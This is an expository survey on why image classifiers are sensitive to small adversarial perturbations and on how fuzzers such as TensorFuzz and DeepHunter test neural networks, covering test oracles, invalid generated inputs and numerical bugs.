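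The score $w \cdot x$ is the sum of $n$ inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If each input may change by up to $\epsilon$, the most harmful change moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight.

If a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs and every weight has size 0.01, changing one input by 0.01 moves the score up or down by 0.0001. When every input changes by this amount in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$. When the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the total change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$. The aligned changes have 100 times this effect, although each input moves by the same amount in both cases.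 With $n$ inputs, this factor is $\sqrt{n}$. For weights of unequal size it is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio can't exceed $\sqrt{n}$, and it is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ for weights that follow a bell curve centered on zero.

Someone who knows the weights can write down the aligned change immediately, but random trials won't find it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance that random signs move this score by 0.5 or more is below 1 in $10^{542}$.

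Having many inputs makes a model sensitive to small changes only if its ordinary scores are also small compared with what its weights could produce. To bring a score down to zero, an attacker must change each input by $\epsilon = |w \cdot x|/\|w\|_1$. In this example, a score of 1 needs changes of 0.01, but a score of 40 would need changes of 0.4, which anyone could see. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, states the condition that scores be small for linear classifiers. The condition tends to hold when inputs and weights point in unrelated directions.

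Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to it, because designers choose units such as ReLUs that behave almost linearly and so are easier to train. They replaced the weights by the gradient of the loss, which gives an attack with only one step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss})$$

On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the attack used on the panda gave a linear softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network 89.4%. Training the deeper network on random changes of ±0.25 hardly helped, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images. Training it on attacked images reduced that to 17.9%, though only against this one-step attack. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar gap between noise and attacks. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen for a particular MNIST network, fooled it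 every time. Random noise about 16 times larger made the digits barely readable, but half of them were still classified correctly.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by counting the linear pieces of ReLU networks along straight lines through the input space. It found significantly more pieces in the attack direction than in random directions, and presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result refutes only the claim that an image and its attacked version lie on the same piece. The explanation just needs the slope to keep roughly the same direction over the distance of the attack, and a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. In practice, the direction often changes slightly. Beerens and Higham found smaller perturbations by recomputing the slopes at every step, which would not have helped on an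 exactly linear network.

### Predictive features that people do not use

Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to so many faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that it does so because the patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

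$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

The sum of many pixels can predict the class accurately and still be reversed by a small change to each pixel. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each equal to $0.02y$ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where the class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The sign of one pixel matches the class only 50.8% of the time. The sum has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time. If an attacker moves each pixel by 0.04 against the true class, the mean becomes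 $-200y$ and the sign is correct only about 2% of the time. This change is only 4% of the noise's standard deviation in each pixel. Training that rewards accuracy still tends to favor the sum, because it predicts the class well when no one has altered the image.

Ilyas and colleagues looked for features of this kind in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They built a new training set as follows:

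1. Take a training image and choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns each class a different one.
2. Alter the image slightly, so that an ordinary trained classifier reports the target class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.

Nearly all the images in the new set look mislabelled to a person. A fresh network trained on this set and tested on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The 43.7% is more impressive because, under the fixed rule, everything a person could see in the training images pointed to the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would have done worse than guessing.

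They also tried to remove the non-robust features. They took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a given training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had good accuracy even under attack. When they used an ordinary network instead of a robust one to make the images, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. According to their theory, networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data learn the same faint patterns, so one attack can fool all of them. This also accounts for the result with the two halves of MNIST.

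Several critics have narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh estimated that a small part of the accuracy with random targets came from visible features that had leaked into the altered images. Such leakage can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where it would have lowered the score. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and don't teach a new network anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples don't exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights.

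Others doubt that "non-robust features" is the right description. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Neither objection refutes the result of the relabelling experiment, but that result shows only that some adversarial perturbations carry information about real images.

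### Overlapping features inside the network

A hidden layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class logits from 512 activations, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out. At most 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some of the classes must share directions. Researchers call this overlap superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, the activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

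$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The last term is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, choosing their signs so that they all push feature $j$ in the same direction, and the contributions add up as they did for the 10,000 pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with a toy network that passes 100 features through 20 hidden units. As they made each feature rarer in the data, the network packed in more features and generally became more vulnerable. Training against attacks reduced the packing. The arrangement of the features evidently matters as well as their number. Vulnerability dropped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, and networks trained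 against attacks were often more robust than their degree of packing predicted.

The evidence in real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition without changing other things. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. It reconstructed the activations of robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately than those of the ordinary version, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. This shows that robust training affects a proxy for superposition, but not whether reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

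Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack on a two-layer linear network with a narrow middle. If $W_e$ is the first matrix, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the rows of the second matrix for classes $j$ and $k$, the best L2 attack for raising logit $k$ relative to logit $j$ is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

They compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and returns to the permitted ball whenever it leaves. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is limited evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two logits, and PGD would follow that gradient on any linear network, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly cautions that an attack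 formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. As the feature arrangements of separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further and seriously consider that it may be the main cause, but neither set of experiments establishes this for real networks.

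### How much of image space a class occupies

Other explanations are based on distances in high-dimensional space, where even a small set of misclassified inputs can be close to almost every input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a synthetic dataset of points on spheres. Its bound on the average distance to the nearest error depends on the error rate but not on the model. For example, if errors cover 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point is on average no more than about 0.10 from the nearest error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. The result doesn't automatically apply to photographs, because they aren't spread evenly over a sphere.

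Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the region that a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as the set of all images to which it gives that class with more than 90% probability:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that increases $p(c \mid x)$, clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 90%. They then calculate the variance $\lambda_j$ of the samples along each of their principal axes and combine these into a participation ratio:

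$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If $k$ of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, this gives $k$.

For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of one class, it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the estimate was over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard network, compared with about 20 for the photographs. Nearly all the samples from the networks' manifolds look like noise to a person.

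Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region comes close to every image, and they illustrate this with an ellipsoid. Suppose the manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in the cube of all images. The expected squared distance to it from another random point is approximately

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of its radii. The difference between two random pixel values has variance 1/6, and the ellipsoid offers no help in the $D - d$ directions in which it has no extent. In their simulation with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.) Even 50 is well beyond the reach of a typical attack: changing every value by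 8/255 gives a squared length of 3. The model reproduces the trend, but it doesn't predict that such an attack would succeed.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under strong attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and those manifolds lay further from random noise. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250.

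The correlation counts against any theory in which robust training leaves these regions unchanged. It doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because training against attacks could produce both the lower dimension and the greater robustness. None of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Training networks to do that without adversarial examples would be a better test of cause.

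A high participation ratio may also be another sign of the sensitivity it is supposed to explain, as a short distance from noise is. Strictly speaking, the manifold has dimension 3,072 for all of these networks, since a small enough change to any point on it keeps the probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread. The samples begin as uniform noise, which is spread almost perfectly evenly, and they keep nearly all of that spread if a tiny change is enough to make the network confident. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which give only 60–70% probability to test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.

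An older geometric explanation does not depend on the size of a class's region. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin argued that the boundary between classes can tilt along directions in which the images hardly vary, until it passes close to the images. The tilt barely reduces test accuracy because ordinary images differ so little in those directions.

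### Stable networks that training does not find

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can in principle be constant around each training image and still separate the classes, which a linear classifier cannot. That leaves the question of why training doesn't find such a network. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, proved that for some problems no training method can find one without changing the network's size. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

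- The network uses ReLUs, and its designer fixes the number of layers and their widths in advance.
- The task has two classes and at least two input values. The correct labels and the distribution of examples come from special families constructed for the proof, and the distribution depends on the attack size $\epsilon$.
- The training and test sets contain independent examples. If $P$ is the product of the hidden layers' widths, each increased by 1, the total number of examples is at least $C/p^3$ and also at least $C\,(qP)^{3/2}$.

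Here $C$ is a constant, $p$ is the permitted chance of failure and $q$ is the number of vulnerable examples. With probability above $1 - p$, some network of the chosen shape then classifies every training and test example correctly. But for every network of that shape, however trained, a single change smaller than $\epsilon$ to at most two input values causes wrong answers on at least $q$ of the examples. Some network of a different shape is correct on all the examples and in a small box around each of them.

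The proof uses examples with two input values, the second of which reveals the label. The examples lie along a line, and their labels alternate between 0 and 1 as the first value decreases. The second value is 0 for one class and a tiny number $\delta$ for the other. A small network can classify every example correctly by dividing the second value by $\delta$, but changing that value by $\delta$ then reverses the answer. A stable network would instead compute the label from the first value. With enough examples, a ReLU network of fixed size can't fit the alternating pattern because it has only a limited number of linear pieces along a line, but a larger network can.

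Bastounis and colleagues connect the giveaway value with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which it closely resembles. But their theorem concerns specially constructed problems, and its numerical conditions are far from those in practice. For two hidden layers of 100 units, $(qP)^{3/2}$ is about a million even with $q = 1$. The constant in the proof is at least 3.9 million, so the theorem applies only with more than 4 trillion examples. The box in which the stable network is guaranteed to be correct also shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. The theorem shows that better training of a fixed network cannot always remove sensitivity, but it leaves open whether photograph classifiers face this obstacle.

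### Compatible causes, and the role of rounding

Most of these explanations can be true together. A network can rely on faint predictive patterns because they improve accuracy, store them in overlapping directions because it has fewer dimensions than patterns, and respond almost linearly to small changes in all of them. Its Lipschitz constant must then be large enough to allow the resulting change in the logits, and many images will lie close to a boundary with another class.

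Researchers disagree over claims that a single cause explains all adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples show that non-robust features are not always involved. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites research showing that networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, so learning from data is not always necessary either. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features alone would not explain why robust networks shrink the dimension of a class's whole region. This is a fair objection to the claim that features are the complete explanation, but their measurements don't establish that dimension is the underlying cause.

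None of these explanations depends on rounding, because they all treat the network as an exact function of real numbers. Bastounis and colleagues have a second theorem about algorithms that can read the training data only to finite accuracy. It concerns whether such an algorithm can find a suitable network, not whether rounding makes a trained network sensitive.

In the sum of 10,000 inputs, rounding changes the score much less than the aligned change does. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case rounding error of the score in FP32 is about $10{,}000 \times 0.00000006 \times 100 = 0.06$, and the typical error is much smaller. The aligned change moves the score by 1.

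## Fuzzing a trained network and deciding what counts as a failure

TensorFuzz, a fuzzer that Odena and Goodfellow presented in 2018, searches for inputs that produce new activations in a network and lets the tester define what counts as a failure. The two main failures it found, a NaN and a disagreement between two copies of a network, are less similar than they seem.

### How TensorFuzz searches

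The search starts from a corpus of seed inputs, which for MNIST are ordinary images from the dataset. TensorFuzz then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an input from the corpus, favouring recent additions.
2. Mutate it by adding random noise.
3. Run the network on the mutant and read out some of its activations, along with any other values the tester wants to check.
4. Apply the objective function, a rule that the tester writes and that acts as the test oracle. If the mutant satisfies it, save the mutant as a failure.
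5. If the activations are unlike any stored so far, add the mutant to the corpus.

The chance of choosing input $c_k$ at time $t$ depends on the time $t_k$ at which it joined the corpus:

$$p(c_k, t) = \frac{e^{t_k - t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j - t}}$$

If one input is added to the corpus per unit of time, the newest has a 63% chance of being mutated next, the one before it has a 23% chance, and all inputs older than the newest five have a combined chance of less than 1%. Odena and Goodfellow found that choosing inputs uniformly worked acceptably, but favoring recent ones in this way was faster. Because the fuzzer mostly mutates recent mutants, small changes can add up over many generations.

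A search that favors recent inputs can neglect most of its seeds. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared three selection rules on four image datasets, using every correctly classified test image as a seed and running each search for 15,000 iterations. Under TensorFuzz's rule, which they implemented as a draw from the five newest inputs and one random one, only 7% of the seeds led to any failure. They attribute this to the fuzzer never selecting roughly 90% of the seeds. Finding no failures in such a search would therefore be weak evidence about most of the seed images.

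*Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced another fuzzer, DeepHunter, which lowers an input's chance of selection each time it mutates that input. After $g$ mutations the probability is $\max(1 - g/\gamma,\ p_{\min})$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls and $p_{\min}$ keeps it above zero. With this rule, 65% of the seeds led to a failure. When Vekariya and colleagues also capped the number of mutations per seed at 100, the figure rose to 78%. (On their largest dataset it was only 49%, but if each iteration mutates one input, 15,000 iterations can't reach more than 62% of 24,166 seeds.)

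TensorFuzz mutates images by adding white noise. One version doesn't limit the total change, and the other keeps the mutant within a chosen L-infinity distance of the original seed, however many generations separate them. Both clip the pixels to the range of the training data. For text, TensorFuzz deletes, inserts or replaces one character at a time.

To recognise new behaviour, it compares the mutant's activation vector $a(x')$ with those of the inputs already in the corpus. The mutant counts as new if even the nearest of them is more than a distance $L$ away:

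$$\min_{c\, \in\, \text{corpus}} \|a(x') - a(c)\|_2 > L$$

Suppose $L = 1$ and the only stored vector is a pair of logits, (8, 2). A mutant with logits (8.3, 2.4) lies 0.5 away, so the fuzzer drops it, while one with (6, 4) lies 2.8 away and joins the corpus. Without a threshold, nearly every mutant would count as new, so coverage would not guide the search. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the logits or the layer before them. They used an approximate nearest-neighbour search to compare new vectors with stored ones quickly.

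Under this rule, a change in any direction counts as new. The fuzzer keeps a mutant with logits (20, 2) because it is very new, even though its margin has tripled and its label is now harder to change. Rounding that varies between GPU runs can also interfere. TensorFuzz accepts this and will store the same input twice if its coverage differs between runs.

### NaNs and broken loss functions

TensorFuzz found a NaN in all ten runs on the MNIST network with the deliberately unsafe loss, whereas a random search that tried 100,000 samples from each of ten starting points found none. If the two methods were equally good, all ten successes would come from the fuzzer by chance about once in 185,000 times. The result is convincing, but it covers only one network and one fault.

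The coverage rule may also have made this fault easier to find. If the unsafe loss took the logarithm of a separately computed softmax, it would fail once the gap between two logits passed a threshold. A search that keeps inputs with unfamiliar activations can drift towards ever larger logits, and so towards that threshold. This drift would not help in the same way to find a defect that appears only for some unusual combination of moderate logits.

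Odena and Goodfellow doubted that gradients could guide a search for NaNs, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN. Yan, Chen and colleagues later avoided this problem in *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* by using gradients to move the input of a vulnerable operation, such as a logarithm, towards the values at which it fails.

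In the 2019 version of the work, Odena, Goodfellow, Catherine Olsson and David Andersen reported broken loss functions in popular repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They combined the fuzzer with property-based testing, in which the tester states a property that a function should always have and the computer generates inputs that might violate it. This shows that the problem occurs in real code, but not how often.

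The objective function can also check for unwanted output instead of arithmetic errors. In another experiment, Odena and Goodfellow fuzzed the opening text given to a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and counted it as a failure if the model repeated a word too often or produced one of ten banned words. In 24 hours each, TensorFuzz and random search both found repeated words, but TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the banned words and random search only one.

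### Two copies of a digit classifier

For their second main result, Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, this time without a planted fault, and made a copy with all weights and activations reduced to 16 bits. The two networks' predictions matched on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then searched within an L-infinity distance of 0.4 around individual images, and for about 70% of them it found a mutated image on which the predictions differed. Random search with the same number of mutations found none.

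Rounding to 16 bits caused no disagreements on the 10,000 test images, so the true rate for images of that kind is probably below 0.03%, not 70%. By the half-margin rule, copies whose logits differ by at most $\delta$ can disagree only when the margin is at most $2\delta$. The test images evidently had larger margins, or rounding did not change the winner on those that didn't. To find a disagreement, the fuzzer first had to move the image almost to a decision boundary, and that movement depended on the function the network had learned.

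Suppose a path leads from a test image of a 3 to a mutant that both copies call an 8. The logit for 3 minus the logit for 8 falls steadily from 10 to −10 along the path, and no other class comes close. If $\delta = 0.01$, the copies can disagree only where this difference lies between −0.02 and 0.02, which is 0.2% of the path. Random noise would rarely produce an input in that stretch. A tester who had both ends of the path could find one by halving the path about nine times, each time keeping the half where the label changes.

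The two copies will almost always disagree somewhere on such a path, because both answer 3 at the start and 8 at the end but are unlikely to switch at exactly the same point. Arithmetic that was ten times more accurate would only shrink the 0.2% to 0.02%. So the 70% mainly measures how many images the fuzzer found a boundary for within 0.4. A little further along the path, both copies give the wrong answer, but the oracle reports nothing because they agree.

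Saving the mutant as an ordinary 8-bit image could make the copies agree again, because rounding the pixel values can move it out of the gap. If no pixel changes by more than 0.4 along the whole path, then 0.2% of the path corresponds to at most 0.0008 per pixel, which is less than a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image.

The other 30% of images aren't necessarily safe. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack fooled an ordinarily trained MNIST network on most images with a limit of 0.25. Their network was different, but the result suggests that a boundary also lies within 0.4 of many images where the fuzzer found no disagreement.

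A radius of 0.4 is large enough to raise doubts about the correct label, because it allows a black background to become a grey of 0.4 and a white stroke to fade to 0.6. At a radius of 0.5, no classifier could keep every digit's label, because an image with every pixel at 0.5 would lie in the box around every digit. Any label the classifier gave that image would be wrong for at least nine of the ten classes.

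If no pixel changes by more than 0.4, a digit drawn in pure black and white can still be recovered by treating every pixel above 0.5 as ink. People don't read digits that way, so a 3 with strokes at 0.6 and extra strokes at 0.4 closing its two loops would look to them a lot like an 8. White noise is very unlikely to produce those extra strokes, so Odena and Goodfellow had good reason to say that nearly all the images near their seeds have a clear class. That assumption is much less safe at the same radius when an attack chooses the changes deliberately.

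### Four test oracles

A conventional program usually has a specification that determines the right output. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) that a learning program infers its rules from training data, often without a complete specification to check them against. Fuzzers therefore rely on substitutes for the specification, and the choice of substitute determines which kinds of failure they can detect.

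The simplest oracle reports any output that is infinite or NaN. It needs no label or second program, but it misses results that are finite but badly wrong, such as those from the FP16 build of DINOv2-L that returned the same output for every image. It can also raise false alarms when applied to intermediate values. For example, when a program computes $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ at $x = -100$ in FP32, $e^{100}$ overflows to infinity. The program then divides 1 by infinity and gets 0, which is harmless because the true answer is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

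Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and reports any disagreement. The second implementation can be a quantised copy, a version for another device or a separately trained network. Xie, Chen and colleagues recommend DeepHunter for the first two uses in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, when developers move a network from a server to a phone. The 2018 paper on DeepHunter had already used it to look for defects from quantisation. If the image has a clear class, a disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Differential testing also misses every mistake that the implementations share. When testers compare numbers instead of labels, they can miss a NaN as well. Any "greater than" comparison is false when one side is NaN, so a test that reports a failure when $|a - b| > 0.01$ will pass a NaN.

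The third oracle uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving cars that Tian and colleagues published in 2018, alters road images by, for example, blurring or shearing them, and checks that the network's steering angle stays about the same. Because the angle is continuous, the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

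For classifiers the rule is that a harmless change should leave the label alone. Xie and colleagues write $O(x)$ for the label that a perfect oracle would give and $M(x)$ for the set of permitted mutants of $x$. They assume that

$$O(x') = O(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in M(x)$$

If a mutation preserves the correct answer, so that $O(x') = O(x)$, then a mutant $x'$ is an error when the network was right about the seed, $F(x) = O(x)$, but changes its answer, $F(x') \ne F(x)$. The fuzzer can automatically check every mutant for a changed answer. It can't check whether the correct answer was preserved, which depends entirely on the choice of mutations.

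DeepHunter's mutations either change pixel values, by adjusting contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or change the image's geometry, by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating it. It may apply pixel-value changes repeatedly but at most one geometric change per mutant, because Xie and colleagues had found that repeated geometric changes tended to make images invalid. Vekariya and colleagues are less restrictive and set no strict norm limit, since they aim to simulate fog, rain and motion blur, which alter many pixels at once. In one of their examples, an automatic contrast adjustment makes the network classify a house number 6 as a 5, though a person can still easily read it as a 6.

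The fourth oracle repeats the calculation at higher precision and reports any large difference between the results. Only this oracle is designed to isolate rounding errors. It can't detect adversarial sensitivity, because higher precision gives a better approximation of the same learned function. The higher-precision calculation can also fail, as the unsafe log-softmax does even in double precision when the logits are far enough apart.

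The oracles give different verdicts on three cases from this and earlier sections:

| Case | Non-finite output | Labels of 32-bit and 16-bit copies | Unchanged label | Higher-precision reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loss with logits 0 and 110 | Failure | No failure | No failure | Failure |
| Digit on which the two copies disagree | No failure | Failure | Failure in whichever copy changed its answer | Failure in whichever copy differs from the reference |
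| Panda classified as a gibbon | No failure | No failure, if both copies answer "gibbon" | Failure | No failure |

### Five premises between fuzzing and robustness

When testers infer from a fuzzer's results that a network is robust, they rely on five premises:

1. The failures that the fuzzer reports are real.
2. Inputs that increase coverage lead the search towards failures.
3. If the network survives many mutations, failures are rare among the permitted inputs.
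4. If failures are rare, none lies close to an ordinary input.
5. The program that the fuzzer tested is the program that people will use.

A mistake about the first premise usually produces false alarms, which make a network look worse than it is. False alarms distort comparisons of failure counts between networks or tools, though they don't directly cause a faulty network to pass. They also waste developers' time, and developers who keep finding them may stop reading the reports.

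The premise is strongest for numerical failures. A NaN is an objective event that anyone can reproduce from the saved input, at least when the arithmetic is repeatable. How much it matters depends on where it occurs. The NaN that TensorFuzz found came from the cross-entropy loss, which needs the correct label. A classifier in use doesn't have that label or compute that loss, so the fault could ruin training or an evaluation but wouldn't by itself have changed the classifier's answers.

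When the 32-bit and 16-bit copies of a network label a mutant differently, the disagreement is real, but it doesn't show which copy is wrong. These mutants lie so close to the decision boundary that the 32-bit copy is almost undecided too, and on some of them the 16-bit copy may be right.

Failures under the unchanged-label oracle can be genuine and still repeat the same weakness. In Xie and colleagues' test on MNIST, DeepHunter reported 2,096 errors from 500 seeds in 2,000 iterations, an average of more than four per seed. With TensorFuzz's selection rule, the count was 680. Neither total measures how many separate weaknesses the network had.

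Some reported failures don't recur when the same network is tested on them again. Vekariya and colleagues saved an image as a failure only if the network misclassified it, so that network should classify none of the saved images correctly. It classified 2.8% of them correctly on average across their datasets, and 7.1% on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a collection of digits cropped from photographs of houses. Rounding the pixels when saving the files could explain this, but so could other differences between the two runs.

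The more important question is whether a mutated image still shows what its seed showed. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three test generators and classified an average of 42% of their tests as invalid, with a worst case of 100%. In one example, adding invalid tests raised neuron coverage from 69% to 81%, so invalid images could make a test set appear more thorough.

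Dola and colleagues judged validity with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. They chose the cut-off that best separated the training data from a second dataset with different contents, and called every test on the second dataset's side invalid. This measures how closely an image resembles the training data, not whether a person can recognise it.

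Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared automated validity checks with the judgments of 220 human assessors. They define an input as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the available labels. Two assessors looked at each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. Of the MNIST images made by the generator DLFuzz, 99 remained, and the assessors had judged all of them valid. Dola and colleagues' automated validator rejected 59 of these. Among the MNIST images from another generator, DeepXplore, it rejected 65 that the assessors judged valid and accepted all 18 that they judged invalid.

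The validator had learned that MNIST digits have a completely black background, so it rejected images with faint noise that people ignore. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how many tests are unrecognisable. The figure may still be useful to a developer who expects the network to work only on images very similar to its training data.

Validity alone doesn't make a failure real, because an image can be a perfectly good digit and no longer the digit it started as. Riccio and Tonella tested five generators, each of which produced 100 misclassified images from seeds showing a 5. On MNIST, the assessors' judgements confirm about 72% of all 500 images as valid and still a 5. On SVHN, only about 23% passed both tests. These are the approximate counts for SVHN, worked out from their published percentages:

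| Generator | What it changes | Assessors agreed about validity | Valid | Valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels (lighting and patches) | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels (noise) | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | Internal features of an image-generating network | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| Sinvad | The compressed code from which a network generates the image | 74 | 67 | 6 |
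| DeepJanus | The curves of a vector drawing | 76 | 46 | 4 |

The last column is a conservative count of real failures. The network may have been wrong about some of the images that divided the assessors, and about some that had turned into another digit, if its answer matched neither the old digit nor the new one. The sample covers only one starting class per dataset and includes neither TensorFuzz nor DeepHunter.

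Even so, how often images kept their labels varied widely. Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, and the validator accepted all of them, but most had become other digits. DLFuzz and Sinvad each produced 100 supposed failures on house numbers, and people confirmed about 35 of DLFuzz's and 6 of Sinvad's. On ImageNet, where the seeds were photographs of pizza and each generator made only 20 images, at least 83% of the valid images kept their label under every generator. The first premise therefore has to be checked for each tool on each dataset.

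## Inputs that cause non-finite or silently wrong values

Since 2020, researchers have built tools that search directly for numerical failures, which are failures regardless of what a mutated image shows. The tools identify operations in a network's code that can fail numerically, then work backwards to find values that make them fail. They have found far more defects than the one planted in TensorFuzz's test network. But several choose the network's weights as well as its input, and a failure found that way may never occur in a network that anyone trains.

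### Unstable functions in deep-learning libraries

*DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) found 252 changes concerning numerical stability in the change histories of the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries. Overflow accounted for 47% of them and loss of precision for 34%. The overflows occurred in integer counters as well as floating-point values, and one counter failed on texts of more than two billion words. Developers rewrote a formula in a quarter of the changes, used more bits or another number type in 23%, and loosened a test's tolerance or ignored its failure in 10%. *An Empirical Study on Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning Programs* sorted 400 bugs from programs, rather than libraries, into nine classes by root cause.

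Some of the faults in the libraries produced non-finite values. One function returned −∞ for the logarithm of a matrix's determinant when the right answer was about −6,719. The determinant itself is about $10^{-2918}$, too small even for double precision, so it becomes 0 if the program computes it before taking the logarithm.

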